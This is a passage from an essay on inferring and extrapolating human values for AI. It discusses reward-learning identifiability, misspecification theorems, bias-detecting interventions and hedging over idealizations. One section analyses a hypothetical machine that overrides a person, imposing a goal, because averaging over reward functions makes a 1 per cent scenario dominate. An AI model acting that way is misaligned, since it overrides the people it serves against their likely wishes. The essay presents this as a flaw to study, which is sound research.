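We could try to get out of this regress by repetition. Suppose that only the order of the two accounts is undecided. We pick an order, ask the resulting Fred which order he would recommend, use that one, and continue until he recommends the order we have just used. What happens depends on Fred:

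| Fred's attitude | If he heard about the forest last, he recommends | If he heard about famine last, he recommends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusts the path he took | forest last | famine last | each order confirms itself |
| distrusts the path he took | famine last | forest last | the procedure never settles |
| has a view that does not depend on his path | forest last | forest last | "forest last" wins from either start |

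Fred's own standards determine the order only in the last case. For some settings, people may well be like Fred in that case. Most of us would probably refuse brainwashing under any reasonable starting conditions, so our own standards could exclude it fairly easily. Those standards are least likely to help where the setting changes how a person judges the setting itself, as with the altruist and the novel.

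Researchers could apply the same remedy to reward learning by asking people which of their choices were mistakes and building the planner from their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann object that these answers are unstable too. They cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions and are partly blind to their own biases. An answer about one's own rationality is also behaviour, so an observer needs a planner to interpret it.

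*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports an experiment that shows both what self-assessment can contribute and how easily a questioner can influence it. Twenty-one people were asked to teach a machine what counts as respectful behaviour in a small grid world, where a blue figure gathers apples among other figures who each own an orchard. Participants commented on examples. A language model then guessed which features mattered to them, suggested others they might consider, and asked them to respond. They then labelled 50 new scenes as respectful or not.

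A language model given the conversation predicted these labels with 68 per cent accuracy, corrected for how common each label was. Without the reflective part of the conversation, its accuracy was 59 per cent. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and reflection raised prediction accuracy from 53 to 65 per cent.

In interviews, several participants said the machine's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect, while at least one kept the original definition. Because everyone labelled the scenes after the conversation, the accuracy figures measure how well the machine captured the values people held by then. The conversation may have helped them express a view they already had, or it may have given them a view that was easier for the machine to describe. Blair and colleagues favour an intermediate account, in which reflection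 turns vague values into definite preferences. Their results fit that account, but different suggestions might have produced different preferences from the same vague values.

### Changing what people experience

A person's answers may be unreliable, but an observer can also change the person's circumstances and see what they do. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that watching a user's choices cannot reveal one kind of bias, and that an intervention can reveal a second kind.

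In the model, a user repeatedly picks one of several slot machines. Each machine pays out with its own fixed probability, which the user has to learn. Before each round, the user makes a random guess at every machine's probability, weighted by how plausible they find each value, and plays the machine with the highest guess. The observer sees which machine the user plays, but not whether it pays out.

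A user with a *static bias* misperceives results at a constant rate. They recognize a win as a win with probability u, and mistake a loss for a win with probability v. A machine that really pays with probability μ therefore seems to pay with probability

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

If u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, machines that pay 60 and 30 per cent of the time seem to the biased user to pay 62 and 41 per cent. An unbiased user whose machines actually pay 62 and 41 per cent, and who starts with the same beliefs, will produce any given sequence of choices with exactly the same probability. No test based on choices alone can therefore tell the two users apart better than chance, however long the observer watches. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, several statistical methods were all right 50 per cent of the time.

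The bias can be arbitrarily severe. With u = 0 and v = 1, the user sees every win as a loss and every loss as a win. They will come to favour the worst machine and look just like an unbiased user for whom that machine is best.

This resembles the contrary planner, except that Biechy and colleagues' observer does not know what the machines pay. In their simulations, an observer who also saw the payouts could tell the two users apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the world works and still can't infer what the person wants. The slot-machine theorem assumes that the user wants to win.

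*Confirmation bias* differs because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the user registers every win, but the more they expect from a machine, the less likely they are to register its losses. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the user's initial beliefs, this user has some chance of playing an inferior machine forever. In one simulation, a biased user's shortfall relative to the best machine was 17 times an unbiased user's after 1,000 rounds.

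The same stubbornness makes this bias detectable. The observer secretly makes the user's favourite machine fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in the machine and leaves, while a biased user hardly notices and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts out confident enough in the machine, a finite run of forced failures lets the observer identify the bias from the user's next choice with an arbitrarily small chance of error.

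In the main simulation of the test, users start out expecting the machine to pay five times out of six. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to pay less than a quarter of the time, and the observer can distinguish biased from unbiased users well. If the observer makes the machine fail only when users choose it freely, the test takes 27 rounds. The theorem's guarantee is much more conservative and would require 260. The simulated bias was extreme, though, with the biased user at first registering only about one loss in 3,600. The test also worked for weaker biases, except the weakest, for which it did not separate the users within 600 rounds.

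Forced failures don't expose every bias. Some users with a static bias overlook some wins but never mistake a loss for a win. They recognize a forced failure as a loss, just as the unbiased users they resemble do. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would detect other static biases, and whether watching for long enough could ever reveal confirmation bias. They add that 16 failures in a row would be intolerable in a real product, that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and that any real test needs consent and low stakes. A user who ignores bad news may also be right about the machine.

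Even a successful test identifies a bias only among the explanations the observer has allowed. Consider a woman who keeps going back to a restaurant after 16 bad meals. She may be explaining the bad meals away, or she may know how bad they were and go back out of loyalty to the owner. The slot-machine model does not include loyalty, so an observer who relied on it would diagnose confirmation bias. Theorem 1 also applies, because a complete policy already includes what she would do after any number of bad meals.

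### When an intervention comes with its own standard

Some interventions change a belief that we can check against the world. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when people train an AI by choosing between examples of behaviour, they choose partly according to what they think the AI can do. For instance, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Someone who trusts the car may prefer the cliff road, and someone who thinks it swerves may prefer the inland road, although both want it to arrive quickly and safely.

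To test this, they showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, and others a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips of the car driving legally, one faster and the other more cautious. With 46 people in each group, those who saw the crashes chose caution more often than those who saw good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with very high confidence.

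An observer who ignored these beliefs would probably infer that the people who had seen the crashes cared more about safety. Since the researchers assigned the videos at random, a difference in beliefs about the car is the better explanation. The experiment therefore gives evidence about the planner that a record of choices would not.

It also suggests how to decide which choices to trust. Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should choose based on what the AI will actually be able to do once trained. They prove that, in a simple setting, a mistaken belief about those abilities reduces the AI's performance at most in proportion to the size of the mistake. In a simulated world with cliffs, accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but an AI that was only slightly clumsy learned more from simulated trainers who assumed it was perfect.

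They therefore recommend showing people a representative sample of what the AI does, and consider it manipulation to pick clips that steer people towards a particular answer. We can apply this distinction without knowing what people value, because it depends on whether the clips match the AI's real behaviour. An extrapolator could use the same rule for "knew more" whenever the missing knowledge is about something we can check.

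### Whether varying the conditions is an experiment

Extrapolators could also run interventions, at least in simulation, and these could teach us a good deal about Fred. They could give him the two accounts in both orders, let him think for a week or a year, place him in different company, and record what he wants each time.

Varying the assumptions would show which ones matter. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 showing that some predictions about how people would behave in new circumstances are the same under every combination of rewards and beliefs that fits the data. An economist who needs only those predictions doesn't have to decide which combination is correct. Similarly, if Fred rejects the paperclips under every idealization condition we try, we can respect his answer without deciding which condition is right.

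Where the answers differ, the experiment can't always show which to prefer. Biechy and colleagues could call one response biased because they knew the machine had failed and assumed the user wanted to win. Dandekar and colleagues could compare each video with how the car really drives. In both cases, something other than the responses themselves showed which one was based on a mistake. The two Freds who disagree about the forest have both heard only true accounts, so we can't use accuracy to choose between their responses.

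We could still look for a hidden mistake. We could ask each Fred to describe both accounts. If each has half forgotten the one he heard first, the disagreement comes partly from poor memory, and we could remind them both and ask again. We could also check whether either Fred has misjudged how likely a famine is. Such checks might resolve many disagreements between versions of a real person. But if both Freds remember and understand everything equally well, as the original example supposes, they will pass every check, and we will still have to decide which of them speaks for Fred.

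## What happens when the assumption is slightly wrong or is hedged

No planner we write down will exactly match a real person. We also can't show that ten years of thought is exactly the right amount, or that Fred should hear about famine before he hears about the forest. A helper may still hope that a nearly right assumption will give nearly right advice. He may also hedge by spreading his confidence over several assumptions or acting only where they agree.

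### When a wrong planner does no harm

For reward inference, Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. Suppose an observer assumes the planner p, but the person really has the planner q and the reward function R\*. The observer sees the policy q(R\*) and settles on some reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under p:

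p(R_H) = q(R\*)

The assumption p is *robust* to the real planner q if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever p(R₁) = q(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for the observer's purpose.
2. p can produce every policy that q can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour that the assumption rules out.
3. Whenever p(R₁) = p(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the observer would succeed if p were correct.
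4. p and q are different planners.

Condition 1 guarantees that the observer ends up with a good enough reward function despite the error. Condition 3 excludes flukes, in which q happens to avoid exactly the cases that p confuses.

Whether two reward functions count as equivalent depends on how the observer will use them. If a machine will do whatever is best for the driver, R_H only needs to have the same best policies as R\*. If the best policy may be unavailable, for example because a road is closed, R_H should also rank the other policies as R\* does. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding bonuses that later deductions cancel, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

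If condition 3 holds, a planner tolerates an error exactly when the error affects behaviour in the same way as some harmless change to the reward function. For example, doubling β has the same effect on the driver's choices as doubling all her rewards, so an observer who assumes half her real β will still rank her policies correctly. (This doesn't help with a new toll whose cost he knows in her real units.)

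In a longer paper from 2024, Skalse and Abate give the results for the three standard planners:

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any real planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

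An observer who assumes optimal choice learns only which actions are best. He needs all of that information to find the best policies, so an error in it can lead him to the wrong ones. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice also learns how much worse the other actions are. If he only needs the best policy, he can get those differences wrong without harm.

The Boltzmann result is encouraging because it doesn't require a person to follow the formula, only to choose what is best for them more often than any other option in every situation. The driver who turns onto the motorway every evening out of habit fails this condition. Someone who keeps their options open can fail it too. Suppose one road is worth 1, and another leads to a junction with five roads, each worth 0.5. If we ignore the delay, a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight 1, values the junction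 at 0.5 + ln 5, or about 2.1. They take the road to the junction about three times in four, so a Boltzmann observer concludes that it is the better road, although it is worse.

Ranking all the policies correctly is much harder, because the person's actual β has to be the same in every situation, even if the observer assumes the wrong value for it. Suppose the driver prefers the coast road by one unit in the morning and by two in the evening, when there is a sunset. She chooses carefully in the morning, with β = 3, but is tired in the evening, with β = 1. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers that she prefers the coast road by three units in the morning and two in the evening. If he can reserve it for only one of her trips, he will choose the morning, although she would rather have the evening.

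### Wrong discount rates, wrong odds and small slips

An observer also has to assume how much a person discounts the future. Suppose a woman on Fred's island can either fish, which is worth 1 to her, or plant. Planting is worth −90 to her now and brings a harvest worth 100 next season. She counts next season's rewards at 0.9 of their value, so planting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 90 = 0 overall. With β = 1, she fishes about 73 per cent of the time.

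An observer knows everything about her except what the harvest is worth to her and her discount rate, which he assumes is 0.88. From how often she fishes, he correctly infers that planting is worth 0 to her. He therefore solves 0.88 × h − 90 = 0 and concludes that the harvest is worth about 102.3. But at her real discount rate, a harvest worth 102.3 would make planting worth about 2, which is more than fishing, so the inferred reward function reverses her preference even though his error looks small.

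If the helper keeps using 0.88 for this same choice, his two errors cancel and he still recommends fishing. They stop cancelling when the choice changes. Suppose a slower crop costs 80 to plant and brings the same harvest after two seasons. It is worth 0.81 × 100 − 80 = 1 to her, so she would rather plant it than rest. The helper calculates 0.88² × 102.3 − 80, gets about −0.8, and tells her to rest.

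A wrong rate matters more when the rewards that nearly cancel are larger. If planting cost 9 and the harvest were worth 10, assuming 0.88 would not change the advice. If planting cost 9,000 and the harvest were worth 10,000, assuming 0.8998 would reverse it.

Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and a small distance guarantees that acting on one loses little reward as measured by the other. For all three standard planners, any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which they regard as very large. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

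The same holds for errors about how the world works. Suppose a driver values a mountain pass at 1 on average, and an observer thinks it is open nine times in ten. The driver might value an open pass at 2 and a blocked one at −8, since 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. But values of 11 and −89 also average 1, so her choices fit both pairs. If the pass is actually open 89 times in a hundred, it is worth 0.9 under the first pair and nothing under the second.

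Assuming that real people don't have such extreme values isn't enough by itself to avoid this, because every reward function, however ordinary, has distant alternatives that fit the same behaviour. The observer also has to stop the learner from choosing one of those alternatives. For instance, if we know that rewards depend only on what the driver does and not on whether the pass turns out to be open, we can exclude the pair 2 and −8 as well as the pair 11 and −89. But such a restriction helps only if the driver's real reward function satisfies it, and Skalse and Abate expect the overall results to stay much the same.

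Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be serious. If β = 1, a driver who prefers the coast road by 0.01 takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who prefers the motorway by 0.01 takes the coast road 49.75 per cent of the time. The two drivers have opposite preferences, but their figures differ by only half a percentage point, which is about as much as chance typically moves either figure over 10,000 trips. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises with every planner in which a small change in reward causes only a small change in behaviour. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because a reward function can combine a tiny preference with large bonuses that later penalties always cancel, so the bonuses affect none of the person's choices.

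This result is less serious than it sounds, because neither driver loses more than 0.01 on a trip if the helper confuses them. The distance is so large because Skalse and Abate compare each loss with the most the person could lose, which is also 0.01 here. The problem with discount rates is more worrying, since large costs and benefits that nearly cancel are common, as when someone trains for years to enter a profession.

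All these theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, not how often errors occur. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong planners caused large errors, but more accurate planners reduced them. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, checking the reward functions it produces and combining it with other sources of data.

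### A person who is still learning

Some planners are wrong at first and improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a viewer who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. An observer sees what the viewer watches but not how much they enjoy it. What the observer can infer depends on what we assume about how the viewer learns.

One option is to assume only that the viewer has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average enjoyment they miss per film, compared with always watching the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by simply predicting that the viewer likes whatever they watched last. If enjoyment of each film is scored from 0 to 1, somebody who followed these predictions would miss at most 1 more point in total than the viewer misses while learning.

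But the observer can't find out anything else. Suppose the viewer watches a thriller every night. They may enjoy only thrillers, or they may enjoy every genre equally, and they have no regret in either case. Any guess will be far from at least one of these two reward functions, and observing the viewer for longer won't help. If the cinema stops showing thrillers, the observer won't know what to recommend.

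The observer can instead assume that the viewer is Boltzmann-rational and that the viewer's estimates of their own enjoyment approach the truth. Then the viewer's choices of films they like less are informative too. If they watch thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent, and β = 1, the observer infers that thrillers have a higher utility than comedies by ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 and than westerns by ln(60/10) ≈ 1.79.

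These figures contain two errors, one from chance variation in what the viewer watched and one from the viewer's early misjudgements. The paper proves a bound on their sum. If the viewer's total misjudgement grows no faster than the square root of the number of films, the observer's average error approaches zero. The bound is weak for genres the viewer rarely watches, because a few films more or less change the logarithm a lot. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, similar bounds on how closely the inferred reward function reproduces the viewer's eventual behaviour.

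The bound for learners doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's result about small slips, because the two papers measure error differently. The bound concerns the size of the error in each number, so mistaking a preference of 0.01 for one of −0.01 counts as a tiny error. Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible error because it reverses the ranking.

The stronger assumption gives the observer more information, but it can be wrong in more ways. The observer must know β, and the viewer must eventually estimate their own enjoyment perfectly, which the paper admits is unrealistic for people with limited reasoning ability.

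### Settings that recommend the same act

We can apply equivalence for a purpose to extrapolation. Two settings of the idealization parameters are *equivalent for a decision* if the values they lead to recommend the same act. The two Freds who heard about famine and the forest in different orders put weights of w = 0.625 and w = 0.375 on keeping the forest. If the crops that could replace it are worth k times as much as in the original example, Fred compares w with k·(1 − w) and keeps the forest if w is above k / (1 + k).

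| Value of the crops, k | Keep the forest if w is above | Famine, then forest (w = 0.625) | Forest, then famine (w = 0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, on poor soil | 0.2 | keep | keep |
| 1 | 0.5 | keep | clear |
| 4, on rich soil | 0.8 | clear | clear |

On poor or rich soil, the islanders don't have to decide which order is right or when to stop. If Fred keeps hearing the accounts in turn, w always stays between 0.25 and 0.75, whichever account comes first and however many he hears. All these settings are equivalent on poor soil, and also on rich soil.

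This equivalence is as fragile as the equivalence between reward functions. Two settings that agree while the soil is poor may disagree once someone invents a better plough. An extrapolator who stored only the verdict "keep the forest" would have no basis for the new decision, much as the observer who knew only the viewer's favourite genre couldn't recommend a second choice.

Part of the theory of misspecification also applies well to extrapolating values. Skalse and Abate show that when two planners can produce the same policies, assuming either one is robust to the other being right, so an observer can use either without knowing which is right. Similarly, the islanders on rich soil can use either order.

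The rest of the theory depends on R\*. An observer who infers that a harvest is worth 102.3 has made an error of 2.3, even if nobody ever discovers it. If there is no fact about which order Fred should hear the accounts in, neither 0.625 nor 0.375 is an error. We can still calculate how each Fred would rate the other's choice. When k = 1, each would rate it 0.25 worse than his own. But this measures only how much they disagree, not how far either is from the truth.

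Without R\*, agreement is also weaker evidence of success. Robustness guarantees that the observer reaches the real reward function, or one that is equally good for the purpose. When several idealizations agree, we learn only that the choice between them doesn't matter. They may all assume something that someone else would reject, for example that Fred should hear about the forest from people who live beside it.

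For an extrapolator who thinks idealization reveals what Fred already wants, the resulting values can be wrong about him. The whole theory then applies, although his true values may be much harder to check than a harvest.

### Averaging over reward functions

A machine that is unsure of a person's values could give each candidate reward function a probability and choose the act with the highest average return. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show how this can lead the machine to override the person because of a reward function it considers very unlikely.

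In their model of overriding, the machine gives a probability of 1 − ε to the person's ordinary reward function, R, and the remaining ε to the twisted one, which adopts the imposed goal once the machine interferes. The average return from overriding is then

ε × (return by the imposed goal) + (1 − ε) × (return by R)

To put numbers on this, suppose that returns can be as high as 100 and that ε is 1 per cent:

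| | By the likely reward (99%) | By the twisted reward (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Override them | 9.5 | 100 | 10.405 |

The machine overrides the person, although it assigns a 99 per cent probability to this making them worse off. It would do so whenever ε is above 0.5 / 90.5, or about 0.55 per cent.

The machine also chooses which goal to impose, so it can search for one that is very easy to satisfy and does little damage as measured by R. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability that God exists outweighs everything else because the reward for belief would be so large.

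In this example, the result depends on the figure of 100, which we cannot infer from the person's behaviour. People's choices reveal how they compare the options they choose between, but in the model only the machine chooses between leaving the person alone and overriding them. We could therefore multiply all the rewards after interference by any positive number without changing the person's behaviour. If we scaled them so that no return exceeded 10, overriding would average 9.505, and the machine would leave the person alone, as it would at any other probability short of certainty.

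Putting all reward functions on the same scale would prevent this override, but we would need a reason for the scale, because the person might really gain ten times as much from some change they cannot yet imagine. Even a fixed scale would not protect somebody who makes mistakes, because the machine would still gain by making them pursue R perfectly.

### Averaging over idealizations

An extrapolator could hedge in the same way, by weighting many idealization settings and averaging the resulting ratings. Suppose a machine could send Fred to a monastery for ten years. Under 99 of 100 settings, the idealized Fred rates staying at home at 10 and the monastery at 9.5. Under the last setting, he has spent a thousand years with the monks, and he rates home at 10 and the monastery at 100. If every setting has the same weight, the averages are again 10 for home and 10.405 for the monastery, so the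 machine sends Fred to the monastery.

Averaging over idealizations therefore has the same fault. The fault may be worse here, because an extrapolator can vary the facts Fred knows, the people around him and how long he thinks almost without limit. As a result, almost any option will probably have some idealized version of Fred who is extremely enthusiastic about it.

Weights on idealizations are also harder to defend than weights on descriptions of a person. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, 1 per cent is the probability that a description of the person is true, and evidence about the person's brain might lower it. If there is no fact about which idealization is right, the weight is only how much influence we give the Fred who lived with the monks, so we can't justify sending Fred away as a reasonable bet on what is true.

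One remedy is to give each setting one vote, regardless of how strong the preferences it produces are. Fred then stays at home by 99 votes to 1. But this fails in the opposite kind of case. If 51 idealized Freds slightly prefer to clear the forest and 49 regard clearing it as a catastrophe, the islanders clear it. A parliament whose members can trade votes would at least let the 49 bargain.

Another remedy is to refuse any act that itself produces the person's later approval of it. This would stop the machine from imposing an easy goal, and it would keep Fred out of the monastery if he could learn to love it only from the monks. But it would also stop the AI trainer from nudging Diana off the couch, because she welcomes the nudges only after exercise has energized her.

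### Acting only on common ground

A more cautious machine could act only when every candidate recommends the same thing. In both examples above, most candidates prefer to leave the person alone, so the machine would not interfere. Bernheim and Rangel are similarly cautious about choices made in different frames when they construct their incomplete ranking.

If we admit every planner, this rule never recommends anything. By Theorem 1, every reward function fits Fred's behaviour, so for each candidate that favours an act, there is another that disfavours it. The rule becomes useful once we restrict the planners. One such restriction, described by the Boltzmann result in Skalse and Abate, admits only planners that take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Under all of these planners, whatever the driver does most often is best for her, so the helper can act on that without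 choosing between them.

In extrapolation too, the rule's usefulness depends on which versions of Fred we admit. If we let Fred hear each account once, in either order, the two resulting Freds disagree when the crops are worth between 0.6 and 1.67 times their original value. If we also include the Freds who have heard only one account, w ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and the rule gives no answer between a third and three times the original value. If we admit every Fred a brain surgeon could produce, it gives no answer at any value.

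Doing nothing when the candidates disagree still has consequences. If the islanders do nothing, the forest stays and people may go hungry. If the chief has already ordered the clearing, doing nothing lets the forest go. The rule therefore favours whatever was going to happen anyway, and that needs a separate justification. Armstrong and Mindermann's model contains no such argument, and it can count inaction as overriding.

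Sometimes a new option can end the disagreement. Suppose people mostly use the nearest trees, so half the forest would provide 80 per cent of its benefits, and the best soil is in one place, so half the land would provide 80 per cent of the benefits of a full crop. Clearing half is then worth 0.8w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 to every Fred, whatever weight he gives the forest. When k = 1, the Fred who wants to keep the whole forest and the Fred who wants to clear it all each value their preferred option at 0.625, so both would rather clear half. So would any Fred whose w lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The islanders could therefore clear half without deciding which Fred to trust. This wouldn't help with a choice that has no middle option, such as whether to give the altruist a novel that works only if they read it to the end.
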